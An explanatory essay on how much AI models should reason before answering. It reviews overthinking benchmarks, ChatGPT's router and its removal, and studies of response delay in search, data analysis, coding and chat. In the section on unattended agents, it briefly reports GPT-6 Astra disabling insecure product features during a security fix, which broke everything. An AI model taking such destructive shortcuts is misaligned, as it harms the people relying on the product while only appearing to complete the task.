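*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, on questions that a bright middle-school student could answer. Responses with reasoning took five to twenty times as long. On simple reasoning problems, the extra time helped smaller models most, and the gain mostly shrank towards zero in models above four to eight billion parameters. It barely helped on questions that only required recalling a fact or finding one in a text.

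Smaller models depend more on reasoning to answer simple questions correctly, and reasoning uses up the time that a small model was supposed to save. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Qwen3-1.7B answered 93.8% of the easy questions correctly with reasoning, while Qwen3-8B answered 95.9% correctly without it. A person who wants quick answers to simple questions may do better with a somewhat larger model that doesn't reason.

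Zhang and colleagues then made the questions harder in stages. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Words written without reasoning | Words written with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade word problems | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| Fifth-grade word problems | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| Harder school word problems (GSM8K) | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
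| Date arithmetic, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Date arithmetic, level 2 | 95.5% | 97.6% | 114 | 680 |
| Date arithmetic, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Date arithmetic, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

The biggest of the 14 models gained 14 points on fifth-grade word problems, a large gain by most standards, although the paper's abstract describes the gains on simple tasks as insubstantial. A model without reasoning can also fail suddenly, as the date questions show. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 32.2% in one step at level 3, where it has to start counting hundreds or thousands of days and allowing for leap years. A user who had received correct answers to a dozen easier date questions would have had little reason to expect this.

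Zhang and colleagues first measure overthinking by length, counting the extra text a model writes when it reasons through questions it already gets right without reasoning. By that measure, about 80% of the extra reasoning on GSM8K brought no benefit. But nobody knows in advance which questions those are, so a user who switched reasoning off to avoid that unneeded text would also have lost the 17 points of accuracy.

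They also propose a definition based on usefulness: overthinking begins when the expected gain from another step of reasoning falls below a chosen threshold. To find that point, they split the reasoning into steps that each arrive at an answer. In one common pattern, which they call Explorer, the model may reach the right answer early but keeps trying alternatives. In another, Late Landing, it works towards a single answer and settles on it near the end. Stopping early would save time in the Explorer pattern but could prevent the model from reaching its answer in Late Landing.

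### Where fast models fail

Models without reasoning do poorly on questions that need a chain of dependent steps or a search through many possibilities. The hard set in *OptimalThinkingBench* contains puzzles involving games, algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry and logic. Without reasoning, GPT-4o got 9.8% of them right and GPT-4.1 got 21.7%, while the tiny Qwen3-1.7B got 29.2% with reasoning. These results are from 2025, and current models may do much better without reasoning.

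The failures can be hard to spot. Some answers included a plan to search systematically for the shortest path, but then used the first plausible one. Answers from a model that does no hidden reasoning can also be slow, because the model may still write out its steps. GPT-4.1 averaged 1,846 tokens per hard question, which takes about 18 seconds at 100 tokens a second.

Putting twelve wedding guests in alphabetical order takes little reasoning. Seating them so that four pairs of relatives stay apart takes much more, though the two requests are about equally long.

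### Wasted reasoning and lost accuracy

Overthinking can waste time or turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Guan, Li and colleagues measured these two effects separately in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026). They recorded a model's full reasoning on a question, cut it off at many points, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. The resulting curve shows how often the model would have been right if it had stopped at each point.

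Suppose a model reasons for 8,000 tokens and then answers correctly in 13 of 16 attempts. If the researchers cut it off at 3,000 tokens, it gets 15 of 16 right, and no other cutoff does better. The Overthinking Ratio is the share of the reasoning that comes after the most accurate cutoff, here 5,000 of 8,000 tokens, or 62.5%. The Accuracy Degradation is the drop in accuracy from that cutoff to the end, here 12.5 percentage points. If several cutoffs tie for the best accuracy, both measures use the earliest.

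Across six models and four groups of difficult tests, the ratio averaged 64.3% and the drop averaged 9.03 points. The average response contained 8,281 reasoning tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that takes 83 seconds, about 53 of them after the model's best point.

The amount of wasted reasoning poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. On mathematics problems, 78.8% of the reasoning came after the best point to stop, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after that point, and accuracy fell by 17.0 points. The extra reasoning mostly wastes the user's time on the mathematics problems, but on the science questions the user may also get a wrong answer after a long wait.

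The 9-point figure probably overstates the harm. It measures the drop from the highest point on the curve, so it can never be negative, and with only 16 attempts at each cut, some of the peaks will be due to luck. All six models were open-weight, dated from 2025 and had at most 32 billion parameters, and none of the tests was trivial. GPT-OSS-20B wasted the least, at 41.1%, so training evidently makes a difference.

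### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Longer reasoning also goes with a change in the kind of error a model makes. *The Hot Mess of AI*, the February 2026 study of erratic errors, uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always replies 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. A model that replies 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so its mean squared error is also 100. Both models miss by 10 every time, but only the second can give a different answer when someone asks again.

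The researchers define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the model that always replies 110 and 1 for the model that switches. Because incoherence is a share of the error, it does not measure how often a model is wrong, and a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models in summer 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety tests. In all of these tests, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder tasks produce longer reasoning, which could explain some of this. But the share also rose sharply when a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on the same problem, where difficulty was constant. That doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency,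 since a model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more consistent.

Larger models' errors were at least as erratic as smaller models' on hard tasks, but less erratic on easy ones. The easy-task result counts against the belief that small models are the steadier choice for trivial requests.

Combining several answers to the same question reduced the scatter, so asking again is a sensible check when a model has taken unusually long over an answer. If that answer was wrong, the next one has a fair chance of being different. Asking again helps less against bias, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time, as most of the 53 models did in the car wash test.

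### How a router decides

A router must choose whether to use extra reasoning before any answer exists, based only on the request and sometimes the earlier conversation. The best router would predict whether reasoning will correct a wrong answer, but many routers predict something simpler, such as whether the question looks hard.

If a system that chooses between fast and reasoning modes sends easy questions to reasoning, users wait for little or no benefit. With Qwen3-235B, they wait 16 seconds for a gain of 1.4 points in accuracy. If the system sends hard questions to the fast mode, accuracy on the hard set falls from 55.5% to 18.9%. Users notice a needless wait at once, but they may never notice a wrong answer, so complaints will tend to push a company towards the fast mode.

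Aggarwal and colleagues tested an openly available router that sorts questions into simple and complex. These are averages over Qwen3 models:

| Method | Easy set: reasoning tokens | Hard set: accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 1,544 | 45.9% | 24.3 |
| Never reason | 0 | 13.7% | 23.7 |
| Trained router | 876 | 41.7% | 46.9 |
| Perfect sorting of the two sets | 0 | 45.9% | 61.2 |

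The router kept 87% of the gain from reasoning on the hard set. But on the easy set it still used more than half as many tokens as a model that always reasons, so it must have misclassified many easy questions as complex. This error is safer than the reverse if wrong answers matter more than delays.

Even a perfect router is limited because it can only choose all of the reasoning or none of it. Guan and colleagues compared the best possible router with two alternatives: setting a maximum number of reasoning tokens for each question before the model starts, and monitoring the reasoning to determine when to stop it. With perfect decisions and the same average number of tokens, stopping partway did at least as well as a preset maximum, which did at least as well as routing. One reason is that a model's reasoning varies between runs in ways that no router can predict from the question. When the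 same model tackled the same question twice, the share of its reasoning that was wasted differed by 20 percentage points on average. The practical methods they tested all fell short of these ideal versions.

### ChatGPT's router and its removal

The largest public trial of routing began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it described as turning ChatGPT into "a single auto-switching system". The router worked message by message. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, its choices depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit requests. In September 2025 OpenAI also began testing the router for emotionally sensitive messages, according to a statement by Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced.

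Many users disliked GPT-5's model router, Goldman (2025) reported within a week of the launch in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Users complained that the switching was opaque and did not always select the most capable version, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto, fast and thinking modes*. Some suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. Some of the anger was also about the older GPT-4o disappearing without warning. OpenAI responded by letting people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and raised the limit on reasoning messages for paying users.

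The router raised the share of free users who used reasoning from under 1% to 7% in four months, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025). On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. GPT-5.2 Instant became their default, though they could still select Thinking from a menu. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

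OpenAI said its reason was "to maximize choice". WIRED reported that the router had hurt ChatGPT's daily user numbers because users cared more about speed than about better answers, but it relied on one unnamed source for that link. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* offers a rival explanation, that OpenAI wanted to save money. Reasoning tokens cost money to generate, free users pay nothing for them, and GPT-5.2 Instant was the cheapest model in its series.

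The public evidence is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Some of it supports the speed explanation. OpenAI shortened two of GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning settings on 10 January 2026 because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and made another small cut in February. Even people using a reasoning model wanted faster answers. But shorter reasoning is also cheaper, so a company trying to save money would have done the same. Reasoning was also a small part of free use even at its peak, which limits how much slow answers could have reduced the total number of users.

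Neither explanation shows that free users were better off with the fast model, and OpenAI published no comparison of how often the answers they received were right before and after the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster to mean better, that the opposite is often true with AI, and that OpenAI should have taught users this. The benchmark results support the case for slower answers on multi-step problems, but slower answers have little advantage on simple tasks such as converting metres to centimetres.

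On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro users too. Saving money on free users therefore does not fully explain the change, though heavy reasoning by subscribers on a flat fee also costs the company money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explained in October that, on these plans, even a request to "think harder" does not change the setting. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety reasons.

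Users now mostly choose for themselves how much the model reasons. In late November 2026, paying users had a slider with five settings, Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, though the higher ones required more expensive plans. Pro uses GPT-6 Astra, and the other settings use GPT-6 Sol. Free and Go users get a smaller model, Luna, and a Think button that makes it reason. OpenAI's help page lists this model as GPT-5.6 Luna, while its October release notes list it as GPT-6 Luna. Business customers can still turn on a setting that adds reasoning automatically when Instant is selected.

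ChatGPT still makes some automatic choices in favour of speed. Since April 2026, it has been able to give a quicker reply to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready, and users can turn this off. This avoids much of the router's difficulty because the system only has to recognise a familiar question.

With the slider, users have to judge how hard their own questions are. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* advises them to keep it low for everyday questions and raise it for planning, research, writing, coding and important decisions. This is reasonable advice, but the date questions Qwen3-235B failed on would have looked like everyday ones. Usage limits may also affect the choice. From December 2026, reasoning in chat shares a usage allowance with OpenAI's Work and Codex agents on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, while Instant does not count towards it,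 according to Huxiu's *OpenAI将Chat、Work与Codex额度合并，付费用户不满并引发AI订阅额度争议* (2026). A subscriber who programs with Codex therefore has a reason to leave the slider on Instant, however hard the question, to save the allowance for Codex.

The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says more settings are unlikely to help, since users largely ignored the earlier model menu. This fits with usage before the router, when people had to ask for reasoning and it made up less than 1% of free use. If free users treat the Think button as they treated the menu, nearly all their hard questions will get a fast answer.

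## How delay affects search, data analysis and coding

When OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's reasoning settings in January 2026, it said that users preferred faster responses. That preference may be a useful guide to which model helps people more, because experiments on search engines and data-analysis software found that people work differently when a computer is slow, in addition to disliking the wait. Researchers suspected this in the 1960s, and designers still use response-time limits from that time.

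### The limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

The best-known response-time limits are three that the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen published in 1993 and applied to AI tools in *The Need for Speed in AI* (2023). A response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, as if the user, not the computer, had produced it. Within one second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought. They can keep their attention on the task for about ten seconds, and after a longer wait they need time to find their place again. In November 2026, at maximum effort, Meta's Muse Ember began its answers within ten seconds, while Muse Wonder took longer.

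Nielsen based the limits roughly on *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968). Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, considered 17 kinds of request people make at a computer terminal and suggested acceptable waits for most of them. Similar numbers appear in a 1983 textbook by Card, Moran and Newell, which sorts human actions by how long they take. *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (Liu and Heer, 2014) summarises that scheme.

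| Time | Nielsen's limit | Example from Miller | Type of action in Card, Moran and Newell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | The response feels instant | Feedback from pressing a key | Seeing successive images as one movement |
| 1 s | The train of thought continues | Showing the next page of a text | A simple response, such as clicking a link |
| 10 s | Attention starts to drift | Completing a chart that answers a complex query | A small complete task, such as editing a line of text |

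All three limits are rules of thumb. Miller called the figures "the best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to check them on practised users doing real work. Dubuc, a software engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, objects in *Magic numbers* (2018) that Miller ran no experiments and Nielsen offered none. Miller did cite laboratory results, but they covered questions such as how precisely people judge the interval between two clicks, not whether a slower computer makes people's work worse.

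The shortest limit, a tenth of a second, has the most support. In perception experiments by Michotte, which Liu and Heer describe, people saw one object as setting another in motion if the second moved within 70 milliseconds of contact. The impression disappeared when the gap exceeded 160 milliseconds. Dubuc cites a 2017 experiment by Forch and colleagues, in which the shortest delay that 20 students using a mouse could notice ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds and averaged 65. The limit is therefore about right, though it varies from person to person. The ten-second limit is less certain. Miller thought a person could wait about 15 seconds for a computer's response and still have anything like a conversation with it.

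Miller's explanation of why waiting hurts is more useful than the exact numbers. Someone who looks up a phone number has to remember it until they have dialled it, so a pause before dialling may make them forget it, while a pause afterwards does little harm. Miller therefore advised that waits of more than two seconds come only after the user completes a step. Miller also expected efficiency to decline in sudden drops as waits grew, because once a person has started thinking about something else, a ten-second wait may be no better than a one-minute wait. Miller predicted that people using a slow computer would ask fewer questions and experiment less before settling for a result.

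### Slower search results

Google tested part of this prediction by delaying search results for some users but not for a control group. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports how the number of searches changed.

| Added delay | Length of test | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 4 weeks | no effect reported |
| 100 ms | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 ms, before the results | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
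| 200 ms, partway through the results | 4 weeks | −0.30% |
| 400 ms | 6 weeks | −0.59% |

These effects are tiny for any one person. With the longest delay, someone who normally makes ten searches a day would make one fewer search every 17 days. Google's *Speed Matters* argues that even a half-percent drop in searches is important at the company's scale.

The effects also grew over time. The 400-millisecond delay reduced searches by 0.44% in the first three weeks and by 0.74% in the next three. After Google removed the delay, the same users still searched 0.21% less than the control group over the following five weeks. Brutlag interprets the drop in searches as a sign that users were less satisfied, but search counts do not measure whether people found what they were looking for.

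Microsoft ran similar tests on its search engine, Bing, and presented them alongside Google's. *The Cost of Latency* (Hamilton, 2009) reports that a two-second slowdown reduced queries per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%. *The Year of Business Metrics*, another account of the same talk, adds that a one-second delay made people take 1.9 seconds longer to click, 0.9 seconds more than the delay itself. The presenters suggested that users had become distracted and needed time to return to the page.

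Hamilton repeats a claim that an extra half-second of waiting cut Google's traffic by 20%. In the test behind the claim, Google showed 30 results on a page instead of ten, which increased the time to generate the page from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. Most of the drop probably had another cause, such as the longer page itself. In Brutlag's tests, delaying an otherwise unchanged page by 400 milliseconds reduced searches by only about a thirtieth as much.

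### Half a second in data analysis

Finding something on the web may take a single search, but exploring a dataset takes many small steps. Liu and Heer tested the effect of adding half a second to each of those steps.

Liu and Heer recruited 16 people with experience of data analysis and gave them two datasets, one of 4.5 million check-ins on a location-sharing service and one of 140 million US flight records. Each dataset was shown in several linked charts, so when someone moved the mouse over the bar for December, for example, the other charts changed to show only December. Analysts call this brushing. Each person explored one dataset at normal speed and the other with an extra 500 milliseconds of delay on every main operation. They spent up to 30 minutes on each dataset and said aloud what they noticed. Half of them had the delay first. Liu and Heer had planned to add a full second, but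 people in the trial runs found the software unusable.

With the delay, people brushed less often and covered less of the data. They also made observations, drew generalisations and formed hypotheses at a lower rate. The drop was mainly in findings that combined several charts, which depend on brushing. People spent about as long on each dataset with or without the delay, so they had not simply given up sooner. Those who began with the delay still made fewer observations and generalisations in their second session, when the software ran at full speed, much as Google's users kept searching less.

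Six of the 16 participants did not report a difference in speed between the sessions, and 15 thought the delay had not affected what they did. Surveying people about whether waiting changes how they work could therefore miss the effect.

The experiment was small, and Liu and Heer counted findings without checking whether they were true. Part of the decline may also have come from how the software kept the slow version usable. It skipped some updates when people moved the mouse quickly, so they saw fewer results for the same movements.

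### Why small steps suffer most

The extra half-second affected some actions more than others. It raised the time for brushing from 20 to 520 milliseconds, 26 times as long. Zooming already took a second, so the delay made it only one and a half times as long, and people did not zoom significantly less. Liu and Heer cite a similar contrast between computer games. A delay of 100 milliseconds made players of a shooting game less accurate, while delays of up to several seconds had no significant effect on performance in the strategy game *Warcraft III*, where planning matters more.

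The same arithmetic applies to an AI assistant. If each attempt costs *w* seconds of waiting and *a* seconds of the user's own time, for reading the result and deciding what to try next, the number of attempts in *T* seconds is

*N* = *T* / (*a* + *w*).

In ten minutes, this allows the following numbers of complete attempts:

| User's own time per attempt | With a 2-second wait | With a 60-second wait |
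|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10 |
| 10 seconds | 50 | 8 |
| 2 minutes | 4 | 3 |

Someone who tries out wordings for a wedding invitation and needs ten seconds to judge each one gets through 50 versions with the fast model and eight with the slow one. Someone who studies each answer for two minutes gets four attempts with the fast model and three with the slow one, so they may hardly care which they use.

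The waits add up like this only when each request depends on the last result. A person who already knows which eight versions they want can ask for all of them at once and wait one minute. But people often work out what they want by seeing results they don't want, so they have to make their requests one at a time.

People can sometimes get better results with fewer attempts if they plan more. Liu and Heer describe experiments by O'Hara and Payne in which people solving a sliding-tile puzzle planned more and needed fewer moves when the tiles took more effort to move. Adding a four-second lockout to each move also led people to move the tiles less and work out more in their heads. A user who expects to wait a minute for a response may likewise write a more careful prompt. Planning is harder in data analysis because an analyst cannot plan around patterns they have not yet seen, whereas a person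 solving a puzzle can see all the tiles.

### From code completion to agents

Programmers use AI for both very small and very large steps. Inline completion suggests the next few words or lines while a developer types, and the developer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or keeps typing. If the suggestion arrives two seconds late, the developer may already have written the line. A coding agent takes on a whole task. It searches the project's files, edits them and runs tests, and it may work for minutes or hours.

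Agents are slow partly because many of their steps have to wait for the one before. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor and the Devin agent, often spent more than 60% of their first turn looking for relevant code. This search commonly takes 10 to 20 consecutive rounds. Cognition trained a small, fast model to run up to eight searches at once and finish in four rounds. By the company's own measurements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed as many programming tasks with the small model as without it, in significantly less time.

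Cognition calls the range between instant suggestions and long runs the "Semi-Async Valley of Death". Graphcoder's *Bridging the semi-async valley of death*, a post on another vendor's blog, places it between about five seconds and several minutes. The wait is too long for developers to stay focused and too short for them to get anything else done. In 2023, Nielsen used an image generator that took about 90 seconds per run, and by the time each image arrived, Nielsen could no longer recall the exact last change to the settings. Miller advised letting users leave during waits of more than 15 seconds and collect the answer when it suited them, but 90 seconds is hardly long enough to start another job.

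This range can rule out the better model. Cognition also wanted a tool that would check code for subtle bugs whenever a developer asked, but the company said the existing models that were good enough were too slow and too expensive to use inside the editor.

The exact boundaries don't deserve much weight. Pan and colleagues call their five-second target arbitrary. They also estimate, without showing data, that the probability of breaking a developer's flow "geometrically increases 10%" with every second of waiting. If they mean that a developer has a 10% chance of losing focus in each second, 41% of developers would have lost it after five seconds and 88% after 20. If they mean that the probability itself grows by a tenth each second, it doubles about every seven seconds, but they don't give the starting probability. Cognition also has a reason to stress the harm of waiting. It told developers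 that a 20-second wait breaks their flow when it launched SWE-1.5, a large model that runs at up to 950 tokens a second (Cognition, 2025).

A fair test of how delay affects coding would copy Google's method, delaying identical code suggestions by different amounts and measuring how often developers accept them. Comparing acceptance rates for a fast product and a slow one is not enough, because the slow one may make better suggestions. Agents need the same kind of test. METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers compared working with AI to working without it, so it cannot show what difference a faster AI would have made.

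### When nobody is watching

Some developers think waiting hardly matters any more, because they give an agent a long task and do something else until it finishes. In March, Osmani (2026) wrote in *The Code Agent Orchestra* that most developers now managed teams of agents, whereas only six months earlier they had been working back and forth with a single assistant.

Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, was at first sceptical of running several coding agents at once, because someone has to review the code and even one agent can produce it faster than a person can read it. Willison started doing so anyway. But when review time limits how much gets done, the agents' speed matters less. Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes over a task and the developer takes five minutes to review the result. With five agents running, the developer always has something to review and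 finishes 12 tasks an hour. If the agents became twice as fast, three would be enough to keep the developer busy, but the total would still be 12 tasks an hour.

That calculation assumes the developer can move from one task to the next without losing time. *Slow AI* (Nielsen, 2025) compares agents that run for hours or days to the batch processing of early computing, when people handed in a job and came back later for the output. Users forget the context while they wait. If it took the developer two minutes to remember what each task was about, the total would fall from 12 tasks an hour to between eight and nine.

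Long unattended runs work best when the developer can specify the result in advance and check it easily at the end. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes experiments at Cursor, which also sells coding tools. A large group of agents built a web browser from scratch, which showed that the idea could work, but the browser fell far short of polished software. Cursor then returned to a task the earlier system had struggled with, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its documentation. With such documentation, an agent can look up many details that it would otherwise have to guess or ask a person about.

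Leaving agents alone also makes sense when mistakes do little harm. In October 2026, Willison wrote about a game whose developers gave Anthropic's Fable 5, and later 5.1, a lot of autonomy. This seemed to be going surprisingly well, though Willison had trouble imagining the same approach for software with more at stake. When the developers had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes from a security review, it secured the insecure parts of the product by turning them off, and everything stopped working. Someone following its progress could have stepped in after it turned off the first feature.

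Other work needs a person at every step. A developer adjusting a page's layout by eye cannot describe the result in advance, and one tracing an unfamiliar bug may need the result of one test to know what to look for in the next. Miller thought that people's patience with a running program would depend on how long they had spent writing it and how many more changes they expected to make. A developer who has spent a morning writing a specification can leave an agent to work through the afternoon, but a developer checking whether a button looks better on the left will not want to wait a minute.

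## How delay affects prompting and judgement in chat

Adding half a second to every step made data analysts explore less, but a conversation with an AI assistant has fewer and larger steps. A person types a request, waits, reads several paragraphs and decides what to ask next. In experiments on chat, delay has affected people's opinions of the answers more clearly than their behaviour, and slower assistants sometimes got better ratings.

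### Two, nine and twenty seconds

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The results cover 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least monthly. Each received $4 for completing three short tasks with a chatbot. About half did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for a study platform or filling in the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to leave marketing and become an artist.

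The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, then the default model in free ChatGPT and now obsolete. Tan and colleagues delayed the first token of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, with the same delay throughout for each participant. During the delay, participants saw a pulsing cursor and no message about thinking. The rest of the answer then appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone. A 500-token answer therefore took about 22 seconds to finish in the fastest group and 40 in the slowest, which is less than twice as long, although the wait for the first token was ten times as long.

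Delay did not significantly affect how many prompts people sent, how often they copied text, or how often they started a new chat. The type of task did significantly affect the number of prompts. People sent an average of 6.20 prompts over three creation tasks and 5.14 over three advice tasks. One likely reason is that people can keep asking for new versions of a slogan, but stop asking for advice once they have a good enough answer.

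Tan and colleagues had about 80 people at each delay, so they could easily have missed a drop of half a prompt per person. Google could detect a drop in searches of less than 1% because it had so many users.

The waits were also a small part of the session. Six waits of 20 seconds add up to two minutes, and the median participant took 25 minutes, or more than four minutes per prompt. Someone who judges each answer in a few seconds might react differently to the same waits.

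Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and described its effect, 12 said they had changed how they worked with the chatbot, and seven of those 12 had the 20-second delay. One put as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid having to send another.

### Higher ratings after a longer wait

After the last task, participants rated the chatbot's answers on seven scales from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 with the two-second delay, 6.09 with nine seconds and 6.11 with 20. Usefulness averaged 6.19 with two seconds and 6.44 with nine. The rating at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either, although the paper's abstract describes both longer delays as better than the short one. Ratings of trust, clarity, relevance and frustration did not differ significantly.

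All the answers came from the same model, so the delay itself could not have made them more thoughtful. At most, it may have led a few people to write fuller prompts. Tan and colleagues did not score participants' final writing, so the experiment can't show whether delay affected the quality of their work.

About 27% of people noticed a delay at two seconds, 66% at nine and 82% at 20. When Tan and colleagues asked those who had noticed what difference it made, 45% described little or none. Nearly a third (31%) thought the AI must have been thinking or processing, and some of them expected a better answer as a result. The wait was acceptable to 14% if the answer was good, and 14% suspected a technical problem, including one person who wondered whether their internet had cut off. Only 7% described frustration, anxiety or distraction. Five people, all with the nine-second delay, used the time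 to plan their next prompt or reread the instructions.

Delay had small effects on ratings, accounting for about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness and 3% in usefulness. Testing seven ratings also increases the chance that at least one will differ by luck. After a strict correction for this, the thoughtfulness result would be borderline significant and the usefulness result would no longer be significant.

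Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended. This limit allowed four extra seconds in the slowest group but only 0.4 seconds in the fastest. If it removed more people with poor connections from the fastest group, the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, the university's summary of the study, presents the findings as a challenge to the assumption that faster is always better. They do challenge it, but they are weak evidence about trivial tasks because every task in the study was open-ended, with no single right answer. The shortest delay was two seconds, so the experiment did not test near-instant answers. Participants had no deadline and could not choose between a fast model and a slow one. Each participant experienced only one delay, so those who waited 20 seconds had not just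 seen the same chatbot answer in two.

### Silence in spoken conversation

Longer delays had the opposite effect when people spoke to an assistant aloud. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people in virtual-reality headsets talk to nine animated characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, wrote the characters' replies, which came after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Every participant experienced all three delays.

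When nothing filled the silence, people rated characters that took 6.5 seconds to reply lower on competence, engagement and overall impression than characters that took 1.5 seconds. They also felt more uncomfortable and were less willing to interact with the slower characters again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character with a 1.5-second delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with a 6.5-second delay as their least favourite. The researchers rotated the delays among the characters, so each of these numbers would have been about 18 if delay had not mattered.

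Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds significantly harm the experience, but their results don't support so precise a threshold because they tested no delay between 4 and 6.5 seconds. When the character was silent while the user waited, only engagement and the rating of speed differed significantly between those two delays. The question about competence asked whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and a long silence makes a character less interactive even when its answer is good.

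The researchers also tried two ways of filling the wait. A spinning icon with a processing sound made no significant difference. A character that touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see" seemed quicker to respond at the two longer delays, but not significantly more competent.

A 6.5-second wait lowered ratings in speech, while a nine-second wait raised some ratings in text. One reason may be that people talking to each other usually reply in under a second. Maslych and colleagues cite research suggesting that a silence of more than four seconds can signal that a conversation has broken down. Their participants could also compare fast characters with slow ones. Most of the errands were simple, such as returning a shirt or checking in to a hotel, so participants had little reason to imagine that a silent character was thinking hard.

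### Bookings, complaints and companionship

In *From Seconds to Sentiments* (Kim, Shams and Kim, 2025), students watched videos of a customer texting with a hotel's customer-service bot, which replied instantly, after five seconds or after 20 seconds. In the first experiment, with 214 students, the customer booked a room. In the second, with 164, an angry customer complained about unexpected charges, and the bot resolved the problem with or without expressions of sympathy. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

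| Situation | What students rated | Instant | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking, no typing indicator | Satisfaction | 5.67 | 5.62 | 4.40 |
| Complaint, plain replies | Willingness to use such a bot | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.25 |
| Complaint, sympathetic replies | Willingness to use such a bot | 4.44 | 5.80 | 5.13 |

For the booking, a 20-second delay lowered satisfaction by more than a point. Showing the animated dots that usually mean someone is typing reversed most of that loss, raising satisfaction at 20 seconds from 4.40 to 5.45. The dots made the bot feel more like a person, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this accounted for part of the improvement. The pulsing cursor in the GPT-4o experiment may have worked similarly, which could help explain why a 20-second wait did so little harm there.

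Expressing sympathy made no difference when the bot replied instantly. When the bot paused for five seconds first, sympathy raised students' willingness to use it by more than a point, perhaps because an immediate apology seems automatic. But the students were watching videos of someone else's conversation, and the slowest booking video lasted over three minutes, compared with 52 seconds for the instant one, so some of their dissatisfaction may have been with the length of the video.

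Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*, tested delay over a longer period. For five days, 160 people in Taiwan chatted with a companion bot that ran on an early version of GPT-3 (text-davinci-001), a model far weaker than current ones. The bot replied either almost at once or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. (The paper gives the fast reply time as about three seconds in one place and 0.1 seconds in another.)

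Participants aged 18 to 23 had an average satisfaction of 4.11 with fast replies and 3.29 with slow ones. Those aged 56 to 81 averaged 3.89 with fast replies and 4.20 with slow ones. Wang and Lo conclude that older adults prefer delayed responses, but a difference of 0.31 could easily be chance in groups of this size, and the older participants were about equally willing to keep using the fast bot and the slow one. A safer conclusion is that the delays put off the younger participants and made little difference to the older ones. Even that may not apply to people with practical requests, because the participants were chatting for company.

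### Waiting as effort and waiting as a fault

People may rate a slow service more highly because they take waiting as a sign of effort, and effort as a sign of quality. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested this with imitation travel websites. While the site searched for flights, some people saw only a progress bar. Others also saw a running list of the airline sites searched and the fares found.

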